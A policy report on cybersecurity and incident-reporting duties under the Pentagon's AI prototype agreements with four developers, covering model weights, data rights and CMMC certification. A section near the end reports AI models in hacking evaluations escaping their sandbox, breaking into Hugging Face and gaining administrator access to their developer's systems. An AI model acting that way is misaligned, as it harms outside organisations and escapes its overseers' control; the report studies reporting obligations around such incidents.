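Jessica Tillipman (2026), a procurement scholar at George Washington University, concludes that the government has failed to secure adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through commercial buying methods, which were not designed for technology this complex. Her paper deals mainly with limits on how the military may use the models, but the concern also applies to security, since an agency that forgets to ask for a term may not get it.

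On the other hand, negotiation lets the Pentagon ask for more than the standard clauses do. Those clauses protect the Pentagon's information, but in a prototype agreement an official could also ask for security around a base model's weights, such as strict limits on which employees can copy them. A company could refuse or charge for it, but nothing in section 4022 prevents such a term, so choosing a prototype agreement did not have to mean weaker security.

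### What changes if a prototype succeeds

A prototype agreement may lead to a *follow-on production* deal, in which the Pentagon pays to produce, maintain or more widely use what the project developed. For an AI model, this might mean expanding from a trial in a few offices to a service for the whole military.

HigherGov's records list all four awards as competed, so a successful prototype could probably lead to production without a new competition. The Pentagon decides whether a prototype has succeeded. Above $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that using the authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify the congressional defense committees at the time. The rule about nontraditional contractors no longer applies at the production stage.

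The security duties in the follow-on deal depend on which of several legal forms the Pentagon picks. A procurement contract would normally bring in the standard security clauses. If the Pentagon instead signs another "other transaction", the parties negotiate the terms again. A company could therefore go from a $2 million trial to a service with hundreds of thousands of users and never come under the standard clauses. A later section covers how the CMMC certification program treats prototype agreements.

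Section 4022 also allows an agreement to let the Pentagon give a prototype to a different contractor as "Government-furnished equipment". The Pentagon might, for example, give an adapted model to a company that builds command software. The model would then be on the second company's systems, under the security rules in that company's own contract.

At the end of March 2026, the public record still described the OpenAI award as a prototype agreement. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had by then begun using AI much more widely, including through GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform it launched in December 2025. This wider use does not by itself show that a prototype agreement has become a production deal.

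### What the released agreements contain

In September 2026, the news site The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents for the four awards. It obtained the documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The article describes original agreements and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

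The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". They also agreed to do a good deal of advisory work. Engineers and policy experts from all four are to join tabletop exercises, where people talk through a simulated crisis. The companies also provide training and seminars, and Google was to lead several on the responsible use of AI.

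For security duties, the most important term is an "information sharing" provision that appears in all four agreements. The Pentagon may give the companies:

- benchmark datasets, meaning sets of test questions or tasks that show how well a model does at military work;
- briefings on the military's missions and the threats it faces, to guide the development and release of the companies' technology;
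- the Pentagon's plans and strategies for adopting AI.

In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and comment on its AI strategy. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI. The briefings could be held in unclassified or classified settings.

This provision makes it fairly likely that controlled information reaches the companies. A briefing on a current threat would often be classified, and an unclassified version could easily contain controlled information. Benchmark datasets are especially likely to end up on a developer's own computers, because engineers need them at hand to test a model. If such a dataset counts as covered defense information, the agreement must include incident reporting. However, the Pentagon could show its slides in a government room without letting anyone take a copy,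 and it could choose datasets that contain nothing controlled.

The agreements also include "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so the companies may change their models based on what they learn from the Pentagon. The phrase could refer to separate government versions or include improvements to the base models that the public uses. The difference greatly affects whether any weights count as Pentagon information.

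The companies do have one kind of reporting duty under these terms. The agreements schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what dangers their future models might bring, so that new capabilities don't surprise the Pentagon. Forecasting what a future model could do is different from reporting that a current one was stolen. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The break-in rules also rely on self-reporting, but they give the Pentagon a right to inspect the evidence afterwards.

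The Intercept reports no terms on cyber incidents, controlled unclassified information, data rights or security standards, and does not mention an Impact Level. This is weak evidence that the agreements lack such terms. The article is about how closely the companies work with the military, and a reporter covering 400 pages might well leave out a routine paragraph that incorporates a cybersecurity regulation by reference.

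The redactions may hide other terms. As the project grew, the Pentagon added new deliverables to the agreements but blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In OpenAI's February 2026 amendment for classified use, it blacked out a whole section called "System Oversight". The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but when the article appeared the government had not yet produced their equivalent agreements for classified networks. Congress has also limited what such a lawsuit can obtain by protecting certain information connected with these transactions from forced disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act for five years, according to the text of the law on govinfo, the government's publishing site.

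### The disputed OpenAI document

A released version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, may not be part of any signed agreement. It lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI must deliver. It defines these as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely decline a request.

OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft and removed it after the company objected. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives reasons for doubt. The site had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received is marked as a draft. Another document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed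 version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and some days after that said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, as both articles disclose.)

OpenAI's account could well be right, since drafts and final versions often carry the same number and government offices sometimes release the wrong file. But until the Pentagon produces the signed text, P00003 is not a reliable source for the agreement's exact terms.

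The dispute matters less for security than for the debate over military use. OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase about refusals, but the heading on testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" also appears in the undisputed amendment of February 27. The text below that heading is redacted. OpenAI therefore very likely agreed to some work on models meant for national security, but the public can't see whether that work involves new weights or only different settings, or who owns the result.

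### What each company owes

All four companies have documented duties to build prototypes, exchange information with the Pentagon, join exercises and forecast risks, but none of these duties requires a company to secure a server or report a break-in.

All four companies probably have a duty to report break-ins. The reporting rule covers every form of agreement, according to the notice that finalized it (Federal Register, 2016), and the information-sharing provision gives the Pentagon an obvious way to put controlled information on the companies' systems. The main uncertainty is whether the Pentagon has done so. If it has kept all such information on its own networks, the companies may have nothing to report under this rule.

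The published accounts do not show whether the agreements require NIST SP 800-171, an Impact Level or any particular protection for model weights, or what data rights they include. A company might meet some of these standards because of other government work, but that would not make them terms of these four awards.

Duties under an agreement fall first on the company that signed it. OpenAI, Google and xAI signed through separate limited liability companies, while Anthropic signed in its own name. If OpenAI Public Sector LLC keeps controlled files on a network that its parent company runs for it, that network is still a covered system, but if it keeps them on a separate network, the parent's research servers may be outside the agreement. Anthropic could also separate its networks, but it could not argue that a different company had signed.

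The evidence differs somewhat from company to company:

- **OpenAI** has the fullest public record, including the only released agreement for classified networks. That agreement lets OpenAI place its engineers with military commands, where they would probably need clearances and have to follow the rules for classified information. Its probable reporting duty for unclassified systems rests on the same inference as for the others.
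- **Google** has a documented role in briefing the Pentagon about adversaries' use of AI. If it does this in classified settings, the employees involved need clearances. The public evidence does not show whether the prototype runs on Google's own cloud, which could bring separate security requirements.
- **Anthropic** said that it would offer its Claude Gov models and "accredited" versions of its business product under the award. Accreditation implies that someone checked the product against a security standard, but the word does not identify the standard or make it a term of the agreement.
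- **xAI** has the thinnest record. The shared provisions apply to it, and it probably has the same reporting duty, but little else is public about what AIQ Phase LLC agreed to protect or on whose computers it does the work.

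## Which assets the existing rules cover, from Pentagon data to model weights

The security terms in the four agreements aren't public, but the Pentagon's standard terms are, and they show fairly clearly what it would be protecting if it used them. This section assumes that each agreement includes clause 252.204-7012 as it stood in mid-2025, and also the cloud clause wherever a developer runs a model as a service for military users.

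Clause 252.204-7012 covers information only if it is subject to official controls and linked to the Pentagon's work. Pentagon documents are often subject to controls before they reach the developer. The developer's own creations are usually linked to the work because the developer uses them to do it, but often no law requires controls on them.

| Asset | Does the clause cover it? | Main reason | What would change the answer |
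|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon documents | Yes, if they are controlled | The Pentagon supplied them for the work | They never leave government computers |
| Prompts and outputs | Often | Users may paste in controlled text, and the model may repeat it | Users enter only public or routine text (the cloud clause still requires incident reports) |
| Mission briefings | Yes, if unclassified and controlled | The company keeps slides or notes | Staff watch the briefing and record nothing |
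| Test datasets and results | Probably | They show what the military needs and where the model fails | The questions are public and the scores reveal no weakness |
| Government version tuned on controlled data | Probably | The weights may reveal the data | The Pentagon decides that the weights are not controlled |
| Government version tuned only on company data | Uncertain | The company made it for the military, but may have put nothing controlled into it | The Pentagon restricts its distribution or supplies a controlled specification |
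| Base model weights | Probably not | No law required controls on them | An export rule or a special contract term |
| Source code and training methods | Usually not | The company developed them for its general business | Engineers write the code for the Pentagon |
| Training cluster | Only if covered information passes through it | The clause covers systems because of what they hold | Someone copies one controlled dataset onto it |
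| Staff accounts | Not as information, but their theft can trigger a report | An account can open a covered system | The account can't reach any covered system |

### Pentagon documents, briefings and test questions

The main difficulty with Pentagon documents is recognizing which ones the rules cover. DoD says it will mark or otherwise identify all the covered information it provides. Most information with an old "For Official Use Only" label does not meet the definition of covered information. If a developer comes across covered information that nobody identified, DoD advises only that it contact the contracting officer.

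Information from mission briefings is harder to track. Suppose an engineer attends an unclassified briefing on a controlled subject and types the main points into the company's chat system. The Pentagon never handed over a file, but the engineer has collected the information in support of the work, and the chat system now stores it. The company would have to secure that system to the NIST SP 800-171 standard.

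Test datasets create a similar problem with the developer's own output. If the Pentagon supplies 500 controlled questions about aircraft maintenance, the clause covers the questions. The developer might then run its model on them and produce a spreadsheet of 140 wrong answers, sorted by aircraft type. DFARS's list of technical information includes data sets, studies and analyses, so the spreadsheet could well be covered too, even if no one at the Pentagon has seen it. It may be more sensitive than the questions, since an adversary could learn from it where the military's AI makes mistakes.

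Whether the rules cover prompts and outputs depends on what users type. If an officer pastes in a restricted repair report and asks for a summary, both the prompt and the answer contain controlled information. The developer can't distinguish that exchange from an uncontrolled one, such as a request for a synonym for "robust", without reading everything, so the practical course is to secure the whole service as if it held controlled information.

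A model's outputs can also be controlled when the prompt contains no controlled information. Bradley's lawyers warn in National Law Review that if a company trains a model on controlled unclassified information (CUI), the model's summaries and analyses may also be CUI, with the same marking and handling duties. They add that the lack of policy guidance does not remove these duties, and that few contractors have worked out how to deal with the problem. It seems hard to solve, because a language model cannot reliably identify which training examples led to a sentence, as a person could identify the restricted sources they used for a report.

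### The argument over base model weights

A lawyer could argue that the clause covers base weights. The definition includes information that a contractor "used" in support of the contract, and a model uses its weights to generate every word of its output. This part of the definition does not require the Pentagon to have paid for or supplied the information.

The lawyer could then argue that the weights are *controlled technical information*, a category of covered defense information. Such information must have a military or space application and would have to carry a restricted distribution statement if circulated. The Pentagon bought these models partly for warfighting, which is a military application. Its instruction on distribution statements allows a document to be restricted to protect a company's proprietary interest, so an official who received a copy of the weights would restrict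 it.

The CUI registry also supports this side, because it has a category for proprietary business information, which includes trade secrets and product research. DoD says information in this category would require safeguarding under the clause. Taken literally, that statement covers a developer's weights, its training methods and most of its internal documents.

The first argument against covering model weights is that the rules apply only where some law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for controls. In mid-2025 none required a company to control its own commercial weights. Developers restricted access to them for business reasons. Those restrictions help the weights qualify for trade secret protection, but trade secret law does not oblige companies to impose them.

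The literal reading of the proprietary category also proves too much. It would turn every contractor's trade secrets into government-controlled information, including the recipe for a commercial paint that the Navy happens to buy. The National Archives definition avoids this result by excluding what a company keeps in its own systems for its own purposes. The category makes more sense as a protection for company secrets that the government holds, such as the pricing in a bid. A base model that a developer delivered to the Pentagon might therefore be CUI on the Pentagon's computers, while the identical file on the developer's computers was not. (Copies on classified networks come under different rules.)

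DoD's guidance on commercial products also indicates that a Pentagon purchase does not turn a commercial product or its data into covered defense information. Without a limit like this, it would be hard to explain why the clause would cover a chatbot's weights but not the source code of the Pentagon's word processors.

Whether weights are software or data is also disputed. The standard data rights clause, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rights in Technical Data* (2023), defines computer software to include programs, source code, algorithms, formulae and related material that would let someone recreate the software. It excludes a "computer data base", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rights in technical data* (2022) defines as a collection of data in a form that a computer can process. A file of a trillion numbers fits the database definition rather well, but those numbers also determine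 what the program does. The answer matters more for ownership than for security, where it probably matters little because the security clause's examples of technical information include both software and data sets.

Overall, the argument that existing rules don't cover model weights is considerably stronger. Export control was the most likely way for that to change. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. DoD says contractors must safeguard information that is export-controlled and related to their Pentagon work. If the rule had survived, the weights of a large model used for the Pentagon would have met both conditions.

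A contract term could also bring base weights under the rules, though Pentagon policy discourages this for ordinary contracts. DoD tells its offices not to add their own requirements for a contractor's internal systems unless they have a specific need for stronger security. It wants contractors to face one standard, which is reasonable when only the Pentagon's information is at stake. Congress later addressed weights in Section 1513, whose definition of covered AI includes source code and model weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*.

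### Government versions

When a company modifies a commercial product for the Pentagon, DoD's guidance protects only information about the changes. This works for a truck with extra armor because the armor's drawings are separate from the truck's.

It works less well for a fine-tuned model. Ordinary fine-tuning can slightly adjust every number in the file, which mixes the changes with the base model. A company then can't store the changes securely and leave the rest on a less secure server. Engineers can instead leave the base weights alone and train a small additional set of numbers, called an *adapter*, to hold the changes. The computer combines the adapter with the base weights when it runs the model. An adapter may be less than a hundredth of the size of the base model, so a developer that wanted to limit its duties would have good reason to use one.

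If the training examples were controlled, the clause probably covers the weights trained on them. Researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce passages from their training data word for word, so a thief with the weights might recover parts of the Pentagon's documents. Bradley's point about outputs applies even more strongly to the weights, which can produce all of those outputs. The lawyers add that training on controlled technical data may bring a model under the arms export rules, which would supply the legal controls that a commercial model lacks.

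The argument against applying the restrictions on training data to a model's weights is that weights are not a document. Most training examples leave no recoverable trace, and a thief might need much effort to extract anything useful. No published rule applies those restrictions to weights. The Pentagon could decide in writing whether a particular model's weights are controlled, and a careful developer would ask for that decision before training starts.

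A government version of a model that a company tunes only on its own data is the most uncertain case. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models a month before its award, so it did not develop the original models under this agreement, although it may have used them for the work. The models are also not off-the-shelf products, because ordinary customers can't buy them. For OpenAI, the link to the contracted work is easier to show, because its amended agreement has a heading for work on "OpenAI Mission Models".

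The law probably requires the Pentagon to restrict distribution of a model that a company has tuned to plan electronic warfare, even if employees wrote every training example from public books. That requirement does not obviously apply to a model that writes better intelligence summaries and refuses fewer requests. For models between these two, the answer depends on what the Pentagon says about the model, and perhaps on whether its officials gave the company a controlled description of how the model should behave.

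To fine-tune a model on controlled documents, engineers copy the base weights onto a system that meets the Pentagon's standard. The clause then requires the company to secure everything on that system, including the copied weights. It doesn't protect the original weights, which stay on the less secure research cluster, where a thief can still steal them.

### Who owns fine-tuned weights

Data rights determine what the government may do with software or technical data, such as modify it or give it to another contractor. Under the standard rules, these rights depend mostly on who paid for development. Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* explains that the government typically gets unlimited rights in delivered software unless the contractor can show that it developed the software at private expense. Under Pentagon contracts, those rights can arise even if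 the contractor never delivers the software. A developer therefore needs records showing who paid for each part of its code.

Under the regulation, officials must trace the funding for the smallest practicable separable part of the software, such as a subroutine. Full fine-tuning leaves no separable part of the weights that the government paid for, which is also the problem under the security rules. According to National Law Review, a developer that uses one base model for both commercial and government work risks a claim that it and the government funded the model together. The government could then assert unlimited rights, even if the developer's own investment was very large. That would badly hurt a company that sells access to the model. An adapter is again easier to separate from the base model.

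The Pentagon has its own reasons to push for broad rights. In August 2025, a month after the last three awards, it published a guide to intellectual property in AI programs. Business Law Today traces the Pentagon's concerns to weapons that the military could not maintain as it wished. A 2006 report by Congress's auditor found that the Army and Air Force had bought systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, without the technical data rights they later needed. The rights to operate and maintain a system don't normally include the right to upgrade it. An AI model may need retraining within months, so the military could depend on the original developer much sooner than it would with an aircraft.

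In 2026, the General Services Administration proposed a more explicit clause for government AI purchases. It would leave ownership of base models with the contractor, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), and would forbid the contractor to train models on government data. LexBlog describes a separate category of "Custom Developments", which includes changes made to a model by fine-tuning. The proposal does not govern the four awards, but it shows that drafters can write terms for models instead of adapting terms written for software.

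Ownership and data rights don't determine who must protect the weights. Clause 252.204-7012 uses the data rights clause's definitions of technical data and software, whether or not the contract includes that clause. A developer could own a fine-tuned model outright and still have to secure it because it contains controlled maintenance data. The government could also hold unlimited rights in a harmless scheduling tool, which would let it publish the tool, and nobody would have to secure it.

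Ownership and security duties interact in practice. A company that insists the Pentagon paid for none of the fine-tuning will find it harder to argue later that the fine-tuned model is government information and deserves the government's help after a theft. To avoid security duties, a company may also describe its model as purely commercial, which supports its claim to own the model.

### Code, clusters and accounts

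Source code is in much the same position as base weights. The definition of software includes source code, algorithms, processes and formulae, so training methods can clearly be technical information. But a company's general training code existed before the award and serves all its customers. Code that engineers write to connect a model to a military command system is different. DoD says documents describing how a commercial product fits into one of its systems may be sensitive, and the same reasoning would apply to the connecting code.

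A training cluster is a system rather than information, so the rules cover it only if controlled information passes through it. One controlled dataset is enough, even if the cluster also holds far more valuable weights. The contractor remains responsible even if it rents the cluster. The developer therefore needs to know about every copy of the data. If an engineer moves the 500 maintenance questions to the main cluster to run a test more quickly, the cluster becomes a covered system, and it may still be one after the questions are deleted if backups remain.

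Staff accounts matter because they connect these systems. DoD treats evidence of an intrusion into a covered network as a potential adverse effect, which makes it reportable. If an intruder logs in to a covered system with an engineer's account, the company must report it even if the intruder appears to have opened nothing, although the password itself is not covered defense information merely because it opens a server. A large developer may use one sign-on service for its research cluster, office software and government work. An intruder who controls that service can potentially reach all three, so it would be hard for the company to argue that a covered system was unaffected.

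### Three invented thefts

**Base weights from a research cluster.** A developer keeps its strongest unreleased model on a cluster with no Pentagon data. An intruder uses a stolen account to copy the two-terabyte weight file over ten days, at about 2.3 megabytes a second, which is too slow to stand out in the cluster's traffic. The developer discovers the theft on a Monday.

The company has no duty to report under clause 252.204-7012, because the intruder did not affect a covered system and the weights are probably not covered information. The company could tell the Pentagon voluntarily, but the Pentagon would have no right under the clause to see the evidence or assess the damage. If the stolen account could also open the network for government work, the company would have to determine whether the intruder had tried to use it there. It would have to report a successful login within 72 hours,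 even if nothing was copied.

The same developer has fine-tuned an older model for government use on 3,000 controlled maintenance reports, using a separate secure system. An intruder copies the tuned weights but not the reports. The company must still report the breach, because the intruder entered a system that stores covered information.

Now suppose the company had already moved the tuned weights to a server that held none of the reports. If it runs that server as a cloud service for the Pentagon, the cloud clause still requires it to report. If the server is internal and used for further testing, the duty to report depends on whether the weights themselves are covered information. A cautious company would report, since an unnecessary report does much less harm than a missed one.

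In either version, the Pentagon's damage assessment would focus on what an adversary could learn about aircraft maintenance from the weights. The thief also has most of the base model's abilities, but the clause gives the Pentagon no particular reason to assess that loss. The theft from the research cluster exposed a stronger model but led to no report.

An engineer who helps a military command use the model keeps a folder on a company laptop with notes from a controlled briefing, a list of questions the model got wrong, and saved credentials for several company systems. An attacker sends the engineer a malicious attachment and copies the 40-megabyte folder.

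The company must report this within 72 hours. It must also check for covered information on any other systems on its network that the attacker may have reached with the saved credentials. If that check shows that the attacker also copied base weights, the Pentagon may learn of this because of the notes.

The duty might not apply if someone stole the laptop from a car instead of hacking it, or if the engineer kept the files only on the command's own computers.

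### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

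OpenAI's terms of service still banned military use at the time, so a defense clause very probably did not apply. Even under the 2025 rules, the clause would not require the company to report a break-in at the same forum if the forum contained only discussions of the company's own research. A state could find training methods extremely useful, but no law made them controlled information.

If an engineer had written even one post on the forum about the model's wrong answers on a controlled Pentagon test, the forum would have been a covered system and the company would have had three days to report the whole intrusion. It would not have mattered that executives believed the hacker was a private individual, because the clause has no exception for private individuals. The company would have had to report even though no customer files were stolen, because a potential effect on the system is enough.

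### Models that broke into other companies' networks

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic found three similar cases in its own records within days. Meta later disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

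The definition of a cyber incident covers actions taken through computer networks without limiting who or what takes them, so an AI agent can cause one. DoD's exception for malware contained in a sandbox would not apply to OpenAI, because its models got out of the sandbox.

However, the contractor's duty concerns its own covered systems, so a defense contractor whose model breaks into someone else's network does not have to report that under the clause. The victim would have to report it if the victim is a defense contractor and the model reached a system with covered information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how late such a report could be. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, went through 141,006 test runs, and notified the three organizations on July 27. The two it reached had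 not noticed anything. If one of them had been required to report to the Pentagon, its 72-hour deadline would probably have started running when it got Anthropic's message, about three months after the first break-ins.

Anthropic says it ran these tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. If so, the tests affected none of its own covered systems, and Anthropic had nothing to report as a contractor.

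OpenAI's position is less clear because its models also got into the company's own research infrastructure. According to Axios, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI said in its technical report that customer data was not affected. That makes a reporting duty less likely but may not rule one out, since a company might not count a Pentagon test dataset on a research server as customer data. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that such a dataset was there.

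If one had been there, the date of discovery would have mattered a great deal. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to a test but decided not to stop it. On July 5 the company found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a software service in the research environment. Another alert followed on July 19, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

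If the reporting period started on June 27, a report would have been due on June 30. A July 5 start would have made it due on July 8, three days before the models began to compromise Hugging Face's production systems, and a July 19 start would have made it due on July 22, the day after OpenAI told the public. July 5 seems the most defensible start because the company had evidence of a serious compromise by then, but a strict reader could choose June 27, since the definition includes potential effects.

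By July 23 OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research models involved. That was a sensible response to a model that attacks its surroundings, but clause 252.204-7012 would have required it only if the weights were on a covered system, and might not have required it even then.

The number of security incidents could also become a problem for the reporting system. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. Companies would have to report to the Pentagon only the incidents that affect a system with covered information, and they can identify those only if they know which of their servers hold such information.

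## November 2025 to late 2026: security certification begins and is halted

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to stop relying on contractors' word about their security. The program's stated purpose is to verify that contractors have put the required security measures in place (Department of Defense, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, 2024). Only its highest level requires security measures beyond those contractors already had to take.

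The Pentagon started putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025. Eight months later it suspended the part that depended on outside assessors.

### Levels and scores

A company's level depends mainly on what information its systems hold. The less sensitive kind is *federal contract information*, which the government supplies or a company produces under a contract, and which is not meant for the public. A delivery schedule is a typical example. A company that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) on its own systems needs at least Level 2, according to the DoD CIO's *CMMC Level Determination*.

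| Status | Requirements | Who assesses the system | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (Self) | 15 basic safeguards | The company | Every year |
| Level 2 (Self) | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The company | Every three years |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | The same 110 | A private assessment firm | Every three years |
| Level 3 (DIBCAC) | The same 110, plus 24 aimed at advanced hackers | A Pentagon assessment center | Every three years |

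(These levels are unrelated to RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights and to the Impact Levels for cloud services.)

C3PAO stands for "CMMC third-party assessment organization". A nonprofit called the Cyber AB accredits these firms, and contractors pay them for assessments. A January 2025 Pentagon memo required C3PAO certification for CUI in the five defense categories of the National Archives registry, according to Morris, Manning & Martin's *New CMMC 2.0 Guidance Issued*. A company whose controlled information fell outside those categories, such as some export-controlled data, might be able to assess itself. Controlled technical information is one of the five categories, so a company handling restricted repair manuals would normally have needed an outside assessor.

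A Level 2 assessment starts from 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. The lowest possible score is −203, according to BDO's *Closing the Gaps*. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) sets the passing threshold at 0.8 of the total, or 88 points. A company that scores at least 88 with some requirements unmet gets conditional status and has 180 days to meet the rest, but it must already meet the most important ones. A company without a current system security plan gets no score.

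At every level, a company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. That signature matters for legal liability.

### Certifying an enclave

CMMC assesses particular systems rather than whole companies. Each assessed system gets a ten-character identifier in a Pentagon database, and a bidder must list the identifier of every system that will handle federal contract information or CUI under the contract. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the rule that put CMMC into contracts, estimates that contractors have five such systems on average.

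An earlier draft of that rule used the broader word "data". Several commenters objected that this could extend the program to information that belonged only to the contractor. The Pentagon removed the word and confirmed that the rule applies only to federal contract information and CUI. This is strong evidence that CMMC was not meant to protect a developer's own weights.

Suppose the developer with the 500 controlled maintenance questions builds a separate network, or *enclave*, for them. The enclave has a file store, eight servers with AI chips, and accounts for 30 engineers. The company copies the weights of a finished model into the enclave, then runs the test and keeps the model's answers there. The company's training cluster, which has 50,000 chips and holds the weights of its unreleased models, sends files into the enclave but receives none from it.

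The assessor examines the enclave and finds eight unmet requirements, each worth one point, all of which the company is allowed to fix later. The enclave scores 102 and gets a conditional status. If administrators of the training cluster log in with only a password, the company loses no points, though it would for the same weakness inside the enclave. The company can truthfully tell the Pentagon that the system it uses for Pentagon data has a Level 2 status.

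The boundary is valid only if the two networks are separate. One commenter on the contract rule noted that the program rule, as first proposed, also covered any system that provides security for a system with controlled information or is not isolated from one. A sign-on service that manages accounts for both the enclave and the cluster would probably have to be assessed too. The boundary can also change after the assessment. The Cyber AB (2026) warned that new equipment, cloud services or software can change it by accident, and AI developers often add all three.

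Enclaves are a normal way to comply. The Cyber AB has its own, in a version of Microsoft's cloud built for government work, and calls the license "extremely expensive". A couple of commenters on the contract rule wanted it to include explicit wording allowing a company with only some Pentagon work to keep its ordinary business systems and build an enclave for CUI. A machine shop's enclave may well contain its most sensitive files, but a frontier developer's probably contains a copy of one model, while the strongest models stay outside.

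### Phase 1

The contract rule took effect on November 10, 2025, according to the Federal Register. The Pentagon planned four phases over three years:

- **Phase 1**, from November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2.
- **Phase 2**, from November 10, 2026, would have made outside certification a condition of award for applicable contracts.
- **Phase 3**, a year later, would have added Level 3 requirements.
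- **Full implementation** would have followed by November 10, 2028, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*.

If a solicitation required a CMMC level, contracting officers could not award the contract to a bidder without a current status at that level. Purchases of only commercial off-the-shelf items were exempt.

The Pentagon dropped a proposed reporting duty. The draft rule would have required contractors to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of any "lapses in information security" or change in their CMMC status. Commenters asked what a lapse was, and several pointed out that clause 252.204-7012 already required incident reports. The Pentagon agreed that the existing duty was enough. A lapse is broader than an incident, so under the draft, a developer that found it had left a server with controlled files open to its whole staff might have had to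 report that, even with no sign of misuse.

### The suspension of July 13, 2026

On July 13, 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Michael Duffey, its head of acquisition, suspended Phase 2 with about four months to go. The instructions to staff, in the DoD CIO's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, went further than a delay:

- Program offices may ask only for a Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessment.
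- They must amend open solicitations to remove any requirement for a C3PAO or a Level 3 assessment.
- Officials must remove the same requirements from existing contracts and agreements before the next option period or in the next scheduled administrative change.

The security requirements themselves did not change. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) quotes the department as keeping all Phase 1 self-assessments "firmly in place", and contractors still had to secure covered systems and report incidents under clause 252.204-7012. The Pentagon can still send its own assessors to selected companies, and program offices can ask for extra protections where law and regulation allow.

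The department argued that certification cost too much and kept new suppliers out. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Duffey said cybersecurity rules were "locking out" startups, small businesses and nontraditional manufacturers. Davies added there were too few assessors to do the work by November.

Estimates of the cost differ widely. The Pentagon's 2024 rule estimated that about 76,000 businesses would need a C3PAO assessment, at $104,670 to $117,768 each, according to Pillsbury (2026). At those prices, one round would cost roughly $8 billion to $9 billion. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the cost to small businesses at over $7 billion. Troutman (2026) cites a much higher per-company figure from the Small Business Administration, up to about $593,800 for a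 small firm. Part of the gap may exist because the Pentagon leaves out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, reasoning that contractors already had to meet them.

There were too few assessors. Assessments started in early 2025, and by August 2026 the Cyber AB counted over 110 assessment firms and about 2,000 certified contractors. At that average pace, certifying 76,000 businesses would take more than 50 years. The Cyber AB replied that the pace was rising and that capacity would be sufficient by the end of 2028, as originally planned.

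None of this applies very well to the four AI developers. A $117,768 assessment would equal about 6 percent of the first payment on each award, a trivial sum for companies of their size. But the suspension applies to companies of any size, so a frontier developer gets the same relief as a machine shop with 20 employees.

### Had self-assessment failed?

Katie Arrington, who led the creation of CMMC at the Pentagon, defended outside checks in Nextgov's *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). She wrote that contractors had been able to promise basic security without anyone verifying it, and that adversaries noticed the gap long before Washington did. The Cyber AB made a similar argument from its own experience. Its self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed, partly because security staff who report problems to their bosses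 may seem to be reporting their own failures.

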